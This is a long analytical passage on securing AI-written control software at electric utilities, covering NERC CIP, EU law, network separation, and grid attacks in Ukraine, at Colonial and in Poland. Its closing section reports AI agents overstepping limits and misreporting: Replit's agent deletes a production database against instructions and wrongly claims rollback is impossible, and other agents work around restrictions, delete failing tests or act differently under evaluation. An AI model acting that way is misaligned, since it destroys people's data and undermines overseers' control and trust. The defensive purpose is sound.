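CIP-011 requires a utility to identify BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) and protect it in storage, in transit and in use. An engineer who pastes a protected substation's network diagram into a cloud-hosted coding tool may be sending BCSI to another company. The utility could break the rule this way even if the finished program is harmless and never connects to a control network.

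Auditors are likely to pay attention to this. Ampyx Cyber reports that NERC's 2027 monitoring plan lists BCSI under its security risks. After the 2025 audits, FERC staff told utilities to evaluate the compliance risks of using cloud services, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025).

CIP-015 addresses intruders who have already passed the perimeter. Utilities will have to collect data on traffic inside the protected network, detect unusual activity and evaluate it. This monitoring should also help with AI-written code, because a utility that knows what its normal traffic looks like could notice when a program starts contacting an unexpected device.

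FERC approved the second version, CIP-015-2, on August 10, 2026. The order says that the approval is effective on that date, which led some utilities to misread their deadlines. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* works them out from the implementation plan:

| Date | Systems that need monitoring |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | High-impact systems, and medium-impact systems at control centres that outside networks can reach |
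| October 1, 2029 | The access-control and badge systems that protect those control-centre systems |
| October 1, 2030 | Other medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach, such as those in substations |
| October 1, 2031 | The access-control and badge systems that protect those |

A medium-impact substation could therefore run AI-written software for almost four more years before its owner has to watch the traffic around it.

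### What Tool C has to meet

Tool C probably runs on a low-impact system, so only CIP-003 applies. The utility needs a security policy, staff awareness, physical protection for the site and an incident response plan. It must allow only the network connections it needs into and out of the substation, and check that engineers' laptops and USB drives don't carry malware into the controller. CIP-003-9 added controls on vendors' remote access, including a way to shut it off.

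These rules don't require anyone to test Tool C, review its code or record that it exists. The laptop rule comes closest, because an engineer uses a laptop to load the program, but it covers malicious code, not mistakes such as a wrong threshold. A utility could load the program into the PLC the same day a coding agent wrote it and still comply fully with NERC CIP.

If the same PLC had a higher rating, as part of a medium-impact system, the utility would have to authorise the change, add the program to the baseline and check that security controls still worked, but it would not have to check whether the program switches the capacitor bank correctly. NERC has separate operating standards on keeping voltages within limits, and a bank that switches incorrectly could contribute to a violation once the program is in use. Those standards concern the condition of the grid and do not prescribe a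 test for the program.

CIP-003-11 will add requirements at low-impact sites to check the identity of remote users, protect their passwords in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or from the site. In its order (Federal Register, 2026), FERC estimates that all 1,673 US organisations subject to the CIP standards will have to adapt. It expects the paperwork to cost each organisation about $15,000 over three years, and the controls to cost small organisations about $19,000 more.

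Two members of the public told FERC that this was too little. Tammer Haddad argued that detecting an intruder without a duty to respond leaves the intruder in place. Michael Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and rules to keep an intruder from moving from one compromised system to another. FERC declined, pointing to the incident plans that CIP-003 already requires and to NERC's work on better guidance. The critics have a point about attackers, but the stricter rules they wanted would not have caught a bug in Tool C, because those rules were also aimed at intruders.

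### Most grid equipment has only basic coverage

In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026), NERC reviewed its own standards and concluded that most of the operational technology that runs generation, transmission and the balancing of supply and demand now lies outside medium- and high-impact coverage. Wind, solar and battery plants account for part of the shift. Many are small, and outside companies often operate them remotely.

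NERC's vice president for engineering and standards, Soo Jin Kim, was more cautious, telling the American Public Power Association that a "growing portion" of the technology lies outside that coverage. The roadmap gives no percentage, so "the bulk" is best read as an informed judgement. But NERC is well placed to make that judgement, and it has nothing obvious to gain by admitting that its strictest rules cover a shrinking share of the grid.

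The NERC roadmap says that even with CIP-003-11, many basic controls will remain optional at low-impact sites, including keeping an inventory of equipment, managing configurations and installing patches. With these controls, a utility could see where Tool C is running and whether anyone has changed it.

For the near term, the roadmap recommends mandatory MFA for remote access to low-impact systems and encryption for grid data that crosses telephone companies' networks. An evaluation of the basic controls comes later, with no fixed date. If it leads to a new rule, utilities may wait a long time for it. CIP-003-11 will probably apply from July 2029, almost seven years after the review that led to it appeared in October 2022. NERC submitted that standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it in March 2026.

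AI appears in the risk survey behind the roadmap mainly as a target for attackers. In one scenario, poisoned training data makes an autonomous voltage system repeatedly adjust several transformers until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power. Tool C's threshold error could cause a smaller version of the same oscillation without an attacker or any training data.

### Whether compliance shows safety

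A utility that passes a CIP audit has shown that it limits access, controls changes and keeps records for the systems the standards cover, but FERC's auditors do not treat this as proof of security. In both 2025 and 2026, they found that most practices met the requirements but security risks remained. Ampyx Cyber notes that in 2026 the auditors also recommended practices the standards don't require.

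Compliance with the CIP standards is even weaker evidence that equipment is safe. The standards are meant to stop people from compromising grid computers, so a utility can comply with them and still run an uncompromised program that sends equipment the wrong commands.

Under US law, FERC and NERC can impose penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. The amount depends partly on how much risk the broken requirement carries and how badly the utility broke it. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations at one group of companies. A utility can be fined under CIP for skipping its quarterly access reviews even if nothing happens. But if its untested program damages equipment at a low-impact substation, it might not have broken any CIP requirement, although it would face other problems, such as lawsuits and scrutiny from its state regulator.

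A finding of non-compliance doesn't prove that a system is dangerous either, because an audit is partly a test of records. Morgan Lewis warns that a utility that fails to demonstrate compliance will often be found non-compliant, and that auditors on site may need a supplier's documents overnight or an expert to explain the supplier's controls. With AI-written code, there may be no supplier to provide them. A model can produce a fluent explanation of any program in seconds, but it cannot supply the record of who authorised a past change. The utility has to record each authorisation when it happens, and it needs an employee who can explain the program without asking the model.

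### The European rules

European law regulates the utility, the product and the AI system separately, so one piece of software can fall under several laws or almost none.

The NIS2 directive requires electricity producers and network operators, among many others, to manage cybersecurity risks, including those in their supply chains and in how they develop and maintain their systems. Senior management must approve these cybersecurity measures and can be liable for failures. Organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The maximum fine for the most important organisations is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EU countries had to apply these rules from October 18, 2024, but many passed their national laws late, so the details and the actual starting date vary by country.

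NIS2 is broader than NERC CIP, which matters for Tool C. Its duties cover the network and information systems that a utility uses to provide its services, with no exemption for substations below a points threshold. The duties are also vaguer, because NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures and contains nothing as specific as a 35-day patch check. Even so, a utility would struggle to defend loading an untested program into a controller.

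The electricity cybersecurity network code, Regulation 2024/1366, resembles the American approach more closely. It covers cybersecurity risks to electricity flows between countries and ranks organisations as high-impact or critical-impact, with stricter controls for the critical ones. The code has been in force since June 2024, but its detailed controls arrive in stages because they depend on a series of risk assessments. A single 60 MVAR capacitor bank seems unlikely to matter much to cross-border flows, though its owner could still come under the code because of other equipment.

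The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products with digital elements supplied on the EU market. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. From December 11, 2027, when the main requirements apply, they will also have to assess each product's cybersecurity risks, list its software components and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

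A program that a utility writes for its own substations generally falls outside this law, because the utility isn't supplying it to anyone. If the utility sold Tool C to a neighbour, it would become a manufacturer. In-house AI-written code may have had less scrutiny than a commercial product, yet the law that would require a commercial supplier to maintain its product doesn't apply.

### Whether AI-written code is an "AI system"

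The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. Providers of high-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest because the supporting technical standards were not ready. Anyone planning around these duties has to check the amended text for the current date.

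The date probably doesn't matter for the three example tools. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Tool C compares a measured voltage with two fixed numbers and opens or closes a switch, so it doesn't infer anything. The model that wrote Tool C is an AI system, and the model's maker has its own duties.

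The definition might still cover Tool C. The Act's preamble says the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but a model chose at least some of Tool C's rules, so it does not clearly qualify for that exclusion. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition consider how developers built a system as well as how it runs, so a determined lawyer could claim that the inference took place while the model was writing the code.

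I think this broader reading is wrong, and most engineers would find it strange. A program that falls outside an exclusion must still meet the definition, which requires the system itself to infer. Under the broader reading, two identical programs would also have different legal status if a person wrote one and a model wrote the other, and a great deal of ordinary software would count as AI systems as models come to write most code.

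Tool C could become an AI system without anyone noticing. Suppose the engineer asks the coding agent to choose better thresholds, and the agent fits a small machine-learning model to ten years of voltage readings and puts it inside Tool C. The program may still be only a few hundred lines long, but it could well be an AI system because it now contains a model that learned its behaviour from data. A reviewer has to check the code for such a model, because the project's description may not mention it.

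Even then, the high-risk category would not automatically apply. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Routine voltage control is arguably part of normal operation. A model that trips the bank to prevent it from exploding would much more clearly be a safety component.

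### The argument over technology-neutral rules

The main reason to keep the rules neutral about who wrote the code is that a breaker responds to a command the same way regardless. Authorship is also hard to establish when an engineer edits a model's draft and a model then edits the result. A rule that required extra work for AI-written code would give people a reason to hide how they wrote it.

The slow pace of rule-making strengthens this case. NERC submitted the virtualization standards in July 2024, and they will become mandatory four years later. On that schedule, a rule about the weaknesses of 2024's coding models would be obsolete long before it took effect.

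Some neutral rules work well, such as the US workplace rule that requires a crew to test a power line for voltage before grounding it. If Tool B drafts switching instructions from an old export and wrongly treats a line as dead, this test can catch the error before anyone attaches a ground. Because the crew checks the line itself, the test works equally well whether the error came from a tired operator, a bad drawing or a faulty AI-written program.

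The argument that neutrality leaves a gap starts from the CIP standards' assumptions that commercial software has a supplier who signs it and issues patches, and that custom software is scarce and has an author who understands it. AI coding tools weaken the second assumption. A utility can now have hundreds of custom programs requested by people who never read them, and CIP-010's integrity check and CIP-007's patch cycle offer the least protection for custom software. Different utilities may also end up with the same flaw in their controllers if they use the same model to write them.

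A rule covering all custom software would close these gaps better than a special rule for AI, because an untested controller program is dangerous at a low-impact substation even if a person wrote it. The rule would require an inventory of custom software at every impact level and a test that each program that operates equipment does its job. Even without mentioning AI, it would affect AI-written code the most because there will be so much of it.

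The strongest argument against a test requirement is the work it would create. A small cooperative may have dozens of low-impact sites and only a few engineers, and testing every script would consume their time. Limiting the requirement to programs that can operate equipment would exempt Tool A and most other office software but still cover Tool C.

Until such a rule exists, the utility has to set its own standard for testing. For the three tools, assuming that the utility wrote them for its own use, the binding rules come to this:

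| Rule | Tool A: outage reports | Tool B: switching drafts | Tool C: capacitor controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | None while it stays off protected networks | Arguably none for planned work; in real-time use, the rules for the control centre's rating | CIP-003 only, if low-impact |
| Protected information (CIP-011) | Unlikely to matter | Applies if exports or prompts contain BCSI | No duty for a low-impact system |
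| CIP duty to test that it works correctly | None | None | None |
| NIS2, in the EU | General security duties | General duties, stricter in proportion to the risk | General duties, stricter in proportion to the risk |
| EU electricity network code | Unlikely | Possible at a high- or critical-impact organisation | Possible at a high- or critical-impact organisation |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Outside, unless supplied to others | Outside, unless supplied to others | Outside, unless supplied to others |
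| EU AI Act | Not an AI system | Not an AI system | Not an AI system, unless it contains a learned model |

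## Keeping administrative tools apart from control networks

Tool A, which compiles outage reports, counts as an administrative tool only while it has no path to control equipment. A new firewall rule or shared password can create such a path even if no one changes the tool. Utilities put barriers between their business and control networks so that a faulty or compromised office program can't reach a breaker. CIP-005 requires some of these barriers for higher-impact systems, but they make sense at a low-impact substation too.

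### Zones, conduits and security levels

Under IEC 62443, the main international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, engineers divide a site into zones connected by conduits. A zone is a group of devices with the same security needs. A conduit is one or more channels through which zones exchange data. For each conduit, engineers decide what may pass through it, in which direction, and who may start the exchange. In the running example, Tools A and B are in a business zone, SCADA is in a control-centre zone, and Tool C is in a zone for its substation.

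The exercise is most useful for finding conduits that nobody thought of as connections, such as a shared folder, a vendor's cellular modem, or the laptop an engineer carries from the office to the substation.

The standard grades protection by the kind of attacker a zone should withstand:

| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources and general computer skills |
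| 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | The same as level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

The owner sets a target security level for each zone and then compares it with the level the installation achieves. A controller capable of level 3 may achieve a much lower one if the installer leaves the factory password in place. These levels measure resistance to attack, not whether a program works correctly.

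### What each barrier stops and leaves open

A deny-by-default firewall blocks all traffic except what its rules permit. A rule might let the historian send data to one server through one port. Tool A then can't connect to a protective relay, even if a coding agent has written a function to do so. But the firewall still passes harmful commands sent through a permitted connection, and anyone with administrator rights on it can rewrite the rules.

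A demilitarised zone (DMZ) is a buffer network between the business and control networks. Business and control computers never connect directly to each other, but exchange data through servers in the DMZ, such as a copy of the historian. To reach the control network, an attacker on the business network has to take over one of those servers and then find a way in from there. Errors in the data still pass through the DMZ, so a wrong breaker position in the original historian is also wrong in the copy.

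Staff and vendors who need to work on control equipment remotely should connect through a jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ that serves as the only entry point. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), jump hosts should require MFA and be regularly patched and continuously monitored. They are especially useful in front of old devices that have no user login. Once someone has logged in, though, a jump host offers little protection against what the account can do. Time limits and session recordings reduce this risk.

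Separate identity systems limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password. Many companies keep their accounts in Microsoft's Active Directory. If one directory serves both networks, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account on the business network may be able to log in to control systems through every permitted connection. CISA advises keeping any Active Directory in OT entirely separate, with no trust relationship to the business one. This adds some administrative work, since two sets of accounts must be closed when someone leaves the company, and it doesn't protect against stolen passwords if people use the same one in both systems.

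A unidirectional gateway, also called a data diode, has a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with no hardware for sending data back, so no software setting can make it work in both directions. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* tells owners to enforce "monitoring only" access with data diodes and not to rely on software permissions marked "read only". This advice suits staff-built tools well, because an employee who asked for a read-only connection may be unable to tell whether the coding agent set one up. But a gateway cannot assess the data it sends out, and it does not block other routes into the control network.

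People can carry laptops and USB drives past all of these barriers. Tool C has to enter the substation on one of these devices or through a jump host, since an outward-facing gateway can't bring a program in. CISA's zero-trust guide calls for encrypting removable media, checking digital signatures, restricting who may use the media and auditing that use. It also recommends opening files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where feasible. A utility should also dedicate a laptop to loading controllers and never connect it to the office network.

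For Tool C, the important check is that the file on the laptop is the one the engineers tested. The utility should sign the tested file itself and verify the signature at the substation.

### Tool B's path out and back

Tool B needs recent breaker positions and voltages, which come from the control network. A sound design gets them out in four steps:

1. SCADA writes a file at a fixed interval, such as every five minutes, and sends it to a staging server in the DMZ. The file gives each device's state and the time of the reading. Because SCADA starts the transfer, no outside computer needs permission to connect to it.
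2. The staging server checks that the file has the expected fields and size, logs it, and adds a sequence number and a checksum.
3. A unidirectional gateway sends the file to a server on the business network.
4. Tool B reads that copy and drafts the switching instructions.

The gateway can't send a receipt back, so the staging server can't confirm that a file arrived. The business side has to detect missing sequence numbers itself. Otherwise, Tool B could keep drafting from the last file it received, hours after the exports stopped. Every draft should show the age of its oldest reading, and Tool B should not produce a draft when the data are too old.

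An attacker who controls the business network can't use this gateway to send anything to SCADA. But the gateway protects only the outward path. Information returns through the operator, who reads the draft and enters the steps with full authority to operate the switches. An attacker who alters the draft, or a bug that swaps two steps, can still affect equipment.

A fixed format removes some of the danger. Each step should specify a device from an approved list, one of a few permitted actions, and the state the operator should see before and after. Without free text, an attacker has nowhere to add a persuasive note, such as one telling the operator to ignore an alarm.

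It also helps to limit such things as the number of steps in the draft, the area in which it may operate equipment, and the time before it expires. Limits inside Tool B catch the tool's mistakes, but an attacker who has altered the tool can remove them. Limits that must survive an attack, including interlocks that stop a disconnect switch from opening under load, belong in the control system.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, also recommends two SCADA safeguards. The system can prompt the operator to confirm each command, and it can restrict each workstation to an area of responsibility. Someone who takes over a workstation restricted to the eastern breakers can't use it to open the western ones.

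The last guard is a second operator, who should also compare each step with the live display and the network diagram.

The live display matters because readings sent along this path can be out of date by the time the operator acts. Suppose five minutes pass between exports, the transfer takes one minute, drafting takes two, and the operator begins half an hour later. A reading could then be 38 minutes old when the first switch moves. A faster gateway would barely help, because 30 of those minutes are spent waiting for the operator to begin.

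Letting SCADA import the draft directly would create a new inbound conduit, and the utility would then have to classify and test Tool B as control software.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI

The December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and its partners mainly concerns machine learning, LLMs and AI agents in OT, not code that runs without a model, although CISA notes that owners may also apply the advice to logic-based automation. The advice on connections still fits Tool B, because a path into the control network is equally dangerous whether it connects to a model or an ordinary program.

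The guidance has four principles: understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the OT task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. Under the second, an owner should first check whether an established technology would do the job. This favours Tool B's design, because ordering switching steps requires explicit rules, and the program doesn't need to call an LLM each time it runs.

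CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network without giving AI systems persistent access to it. When data must go to the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfers and staging buffers that staff can audit. New connections should go through the owner's existing approval process and DMZ or jump hosts. An AI project with its own cloud connection would bypass those barriers, so owners should ask vendors whether the product can run on site without continuous internet access. Owners should also be able to turn off its AI features.

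A one-way transfer can still expose sensitive information. Network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic remain useful to an attacker for years, while a single voltage reading usually loses its value quickly. Readings can last longer if a developer trains a model on them. Tool B needs part of the network's layout to work out the right order of steps, so its files on the business side need protection even though they can't be used to send a command.

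Owners also need a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and a threshold for when to do it, such as a drop in the AI system's accuracy. The fallback requires staff who can still do the work, so CISA recommends training them to keep up their operating skills and to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors. Operators who use Tool B should therefore write some switching instructions by hand even when the tool is working.

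The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Logs should identify the AI system separately from human users and other machines. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or a model made a change.

The guidance's firmest judgment is that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions for OT, where "safety" means physical safety, not cybersecurity. CISA bases this on how the technology behaves and gives no failure rate, but the judgment is sensible for decisions such as whether a line is safe to ground.

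The judgment allows LLMs that summarise maintenance records. It also doesn't prohibit using an LLM to write Tool C, provided that engineers decide what the controller must do and test that it does so.

### Zero trust and its limits in OT

A network that relies only on zones tends to trust whatever is already inside a zone. Under zero trust, the defender assumes that an attacker has already broken in and checks the identity and circumstances behind each access request. CISA's guide, written with the departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, adapts this approach to control systems. The guide is meant for federal agencies, but any system owner can use its advice.

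The agencies say zero-trust products from IT should not be copied unchanged into control networks. They insist on emergency access through documented "break-glass" accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. Many old controllers can't check identity, so the owner has to check it in front of them, for example at a jump host, and monitor the traffic beyond that point.

Within a zone, owners can use microsegmentation, which divides the network into much smaller areas with their own rules. It can separate safety systems from ordinary controls, or set permissions for individual values inside a PLC. For example, SCADA might be able to read the voltage that Tool C measures but not change Tool C's thresholds. A reporting program with a bug then couldn't change them through SCADA either.

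The guide ranks digital signatures above encryption for much OT traffic, because a command's authenticity usually matters more than its secrecy. Signature failures are also less disruptive, since operations can continue after a certificate expires if messages remain readable.

CISA still regards segmentation as one of the most effective controls in OT, but warns that people can bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive rules. Owners should avoid buying equipment that depends on isolation for its security, and should design each zone to keep working without outside networks.

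### How separation has failed

#### Ukraine, 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had sent infected Office documents to people on the business networks, stolen credentials, and entered the control networks remotely through virtual private networks (VPNs). Then they opened breakers with the companies' own control software. At one company this disconnected 30 substations for three hours. The attackers also wiped computers and corrupted the firmware of communications devices to delay the recovery, but staff restored power by operating manually.

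The most important missing control was probably multi-factor authentication on the VPNs. SANS and E-ISAC also found that the firewall allowed remote administration and that nobody appeared to be continuously monitoring the control network. The attackers may have had six months or more to study that network. Allowing only approved programs to run would not have stopped the final stage, because the attackers were using approved programs.

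These findings are somewhat uncertain. SANS and E-ISAC relied heavily on public information. According to CISA, the US government team interviewed staff at six organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence.

#### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted Colonial Pipeline's business IT systems with ransomware. Colonial disconnected its operational systems to keep the attackers from spreading to them, which left the pipeline unusable. *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), a hearing record, describes fuel shortages and panic buying along the East Coast. Thompson (2021) told a House committee in *Hearing Statement of Chairman Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)* that the pipeline supplied 45% of the region's fuel and was shut for nearly a week.

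The attackers entered through an old VPN account that Colonial did not intend to be in use and that had no multi-factor authentication. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, said that "it was not a Colonial123-type password" (Carrier Management, 2021), but even a complicated password gives no protection once someone has stolen it.

Colonial also seems to have lacked a tested way to run the pipeline without its normal systems. The US pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of $986,400 and alleged that poor planning for a manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the national disruption, according to Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*. The alleged failures included an untested communication plan for manual operation at six locations, as Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*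 explains. Disconnecting was still a reasonable choice because Colonial could not tell how far the attackers had got, but a tested plan might have made it far less disruptive.

#### Poland, 2025

On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat-and-power plant serving nearly half a million customers. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, described the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). Each wind or solar site had an internet-facing device that served as both firewall and VPN, and its accounts did not require multi-factor authentication. Companies in the industry often reused accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of them.

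Once inside, the attackers found remote terminal units with factory-default passwords. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some units, causing them to restart endlessly, and deleted files on others. In two cases they disabled protective relays. Grid operators lost communication with the sites, but the sites kept generating power. CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The missing controls were multi-factor authentication and unique passwords. At sites where the operator's computer had a different local administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer was not damaged.

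At the large plant, jump hosts did not keep the attackers out because the VPN device stored login details for some of them. Once inside the VPN, the attackers could open a jump host without entering another password. They also obtained privileged accounts in the company's Active Directory and could move freely through its systems, including many with "scada" in their names. The VPN lacked MFA, and the company probably lacked separate identity systems. Security software on the computers blocked the file-wiping program before it could wipe any files.

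A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, had a less obvious weakness. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers reached it from a wind farm through a private cellular network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. The wind farm connected its controls to the cellular router by a serial link, as the operator required. But the router also had an ordinary network port for administration, and the operator had set no rules for it.

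The attackers entered through that port, scanned the private network and found a controller at the heat plant with a default administrator password. From there they stopped the plant's PLCs, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Operators recovered quickly by reloading the control programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The private network lacked client isolation, a setting that stops one connected device from contacting another. CERT Polska found that this omission is common in Poland. It recommends treating a private cellular network as untrusted, and treating it like the internet if the owner can't verify how it is set up. The plant's firewall withstood the attackers' login attempts, but they had already found a way around it.

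All three attacks depended on remote access that apparently lacked a second login factor. IEC 62443 requires a second factor for access from untrusted networks only at security level 3 and above, so an owner aiming for level 2 at a small site could leave it out. Sophisticated attackers use simple methods when those work, so a level based on the expected attacker's skill can be a poor guide to which controls matter.

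Each of these attacks went through a connection that someone had set up for ordinary work, though none started with AI-written software. Employees who can use AI to build a tool in a day will want more such connections, and an attacker can use a forgotten one years after the tool is gone.

### How to check the separation

In a rule review, reviewers check each firewall rule against a current, written need and remove any rule that lacks one. They should judge a rule by its addresses and ports, not its name, because on some of the Polish operator computers the attackers created a firewall rule called "Microsoft Update" that opened a port for file access and remote commands. The review should also cover VPN accounts, since Colonial's unused account might not have stood out in a list of firewall rules.

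Flow logs record which computers exchange data, when, and how much. A network tap can collect them without adding load to old devices. The utility then compares the logged traffic with its list of conduits. For Tool B, any traffic from the business network towards SCADA would be a reason to investigate. CISA's zero-trust guide also treats excessive traffic into OT as a possible sign of poor segmentation.

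Logs help only if someone reads them in time. At the smaller Polish plant, network records showed the attackers scanning for control equipment eight days before the turbine stopped, yet the plant first blamed contractors for the shutdown. CIP-015 will gradually require monitoring at larger American sites, but a utility can start earlier.

A reachability test tries connections that should fail. A tester uses the computer that runs Tool A to try to reach an address in the control zone, and checks that nothing gets through. The test can reveal a forgotten cable or a faulty rule that is missing from the network diagram. The tester should not run an ordinary network scan against live controllers, because a scan can knock an old device offline. The tester can instead place a spare computer in the control zone as the target, or test during an outage.

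The test result covers only the routes the testers tried. A test started from the Polish plant's office would have missed the route through the wind farm, so testers also need to start from cellular networks, vendors' connections and neighbouring sites.

In the most demanding check, staff disconnect the business network during a planned shift in mild weather, keep running the control centre, and see what stops working. They may find that SCADA depends on a business server for logins, software licences or the correct time. They may also find that operators have come to depend on Tool B, although it was approved as a convenience.

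SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access and separate the control systems safely. CISA's zero-trust guide adds that incident plans should name the people with authority to disconnect systems, and should be reviewed at least quarterly and tested at least annually. Colonial's experience suggests that rehearsals should also include restarting, which was harder than shutting down.

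### The price in convenience and patching

Separation slows routine work. An engineer can't fix a controller from an office desk, a vendor has to wait for an approved time window, and the person who built Tool B has to debug it with exported files. CISA warns that delays in granting temporary access may encourage "shadow IT", meaning systems that staff set up without approval. Staff are less likely to build their own connection to SCADA if approved exports are easy to get.

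Patching is harder to reconcile with separation. A one-way gateway that sends data out can't bring a patch in, so patches and new versions of Tool C need another route. That route is more attractive to an attacker than the gateway, so the utility has to guard it more closely. For security software, CISA suggests a staging server in the DMZ that downloads updates and pushes them to the control network, so that devices there need no direct connection to the vendor.

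Most control equipment can be patched only during a maintenance window, and a small utility may not be able to afford a test system that matches production. CISA recommends isolating vulnerable devices more tightly until they can be patched, and patching firewalls and remote-access systems more often because the separation between networks depends on them. Some of the compromised Polish VPN devices had known vulnerabilities for long periods.

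A small cooperative can't do all of this at once. It should begin by requiring MFA for remote access, closing unused accounts and replacing default passwords. These measures are cheap and address weaknesses seen in the attacks above. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that CISA also tells owners to require suppliers and installers to change default passwords. A gateway makes sense next if the cooperative regularly exports control data. Until it can afford one, it could run Tool B, with no permanent connection, on files that an operator exports for each planned job.

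## Limiting what AI coding tools and agents can see and do

The finished Tool A, the outage-report compiler, can't open a breaker, but the coding agent that writes it might be able to. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and installs software on the computer where an employee starts it. Unless someone restricts it, it can usually do whatever that employee can do there. A utility therefore has to limit what the agent can see and do, even when the finished program is harmless.

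If the model runs in the cloud, the agent sends it the contents of files related to the task. An employee can therefore disclose a substation's network diagram just by keeping it in the same folder as the code. The agent may also find passwords in that folder, or use accounts the employee is already logged in to. It may download a package (ready-made software), and many packages run a script with the employee's permissions when installed. If the employee's laptop has a VPN connection to the control network, the agent can send commands over it too.

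### Why an instruction is not a barrier

People often try to control an agent by telling it what not to do. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a business application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, he had repeatedly told the agent, sometimes in capital letters, to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him a rollback was impossible, but one worked when he tried it.

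The agent could delete the records because it had access to the live database while it was developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That was the right fix because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

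Telling an agent not to do something makes the action less likely but doesn't prevent it. A database can be set to reject all delete commands from the agent's account, whatever text the model has processed, including text from an attacker. Instructions are still worth writing because an agent that follows them attempts blocked actions less often.

Instructions also cannot forbid every shortcut an AI agent might take. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, cited a press report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had not approved the removal and probably never thought to forbid it.

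### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it contains over 100 recommendations in 30 pages and has no legal force, though the law firm expects it may influence regulators.

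The agencies' central advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest looking for a less risky solution first, which could mean dropping a low-value process. For example, before building Tool A, a team could check whether anyone reads the reports.

The guidance groups the risks under five headings. The examples here apply them to a utility's coding agents:

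| Risk | What can happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, and an attacker who hijacks it gains that access | The agent building Tool A runs as a database administrator |
| Design and configuration | Networks are poorly separated, or the system checks permissions only at start-up | A permission granted for one job still works after the job ends |
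| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in an unintended way, or follows an attacker's instructions | Told to make a failing test pass, the agent deletes the test |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A compromised add-on feeds false information to several agents |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | The log shows only the engineer's name |

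In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Anyone who can instruct an agent can effectively use its permissions, so an agent should have no more access than the least trusted person who can give it a task.

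The agencies warn that some agents behave differently during an evaluation, so testing gives only limited reassurance. They recommend starting with narrow access, widening it as evidence accumulates, and narrowing it again after a failure. A person must approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. Until methods and standards mature, organisations should plan for unexpected behaviour and put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

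This is sound advice, but a small utility will find it hard to use as a checklist. Some recommendations are for companies that train models. Others, such as requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged request, are unrealistic for a cooperative with two engineers.

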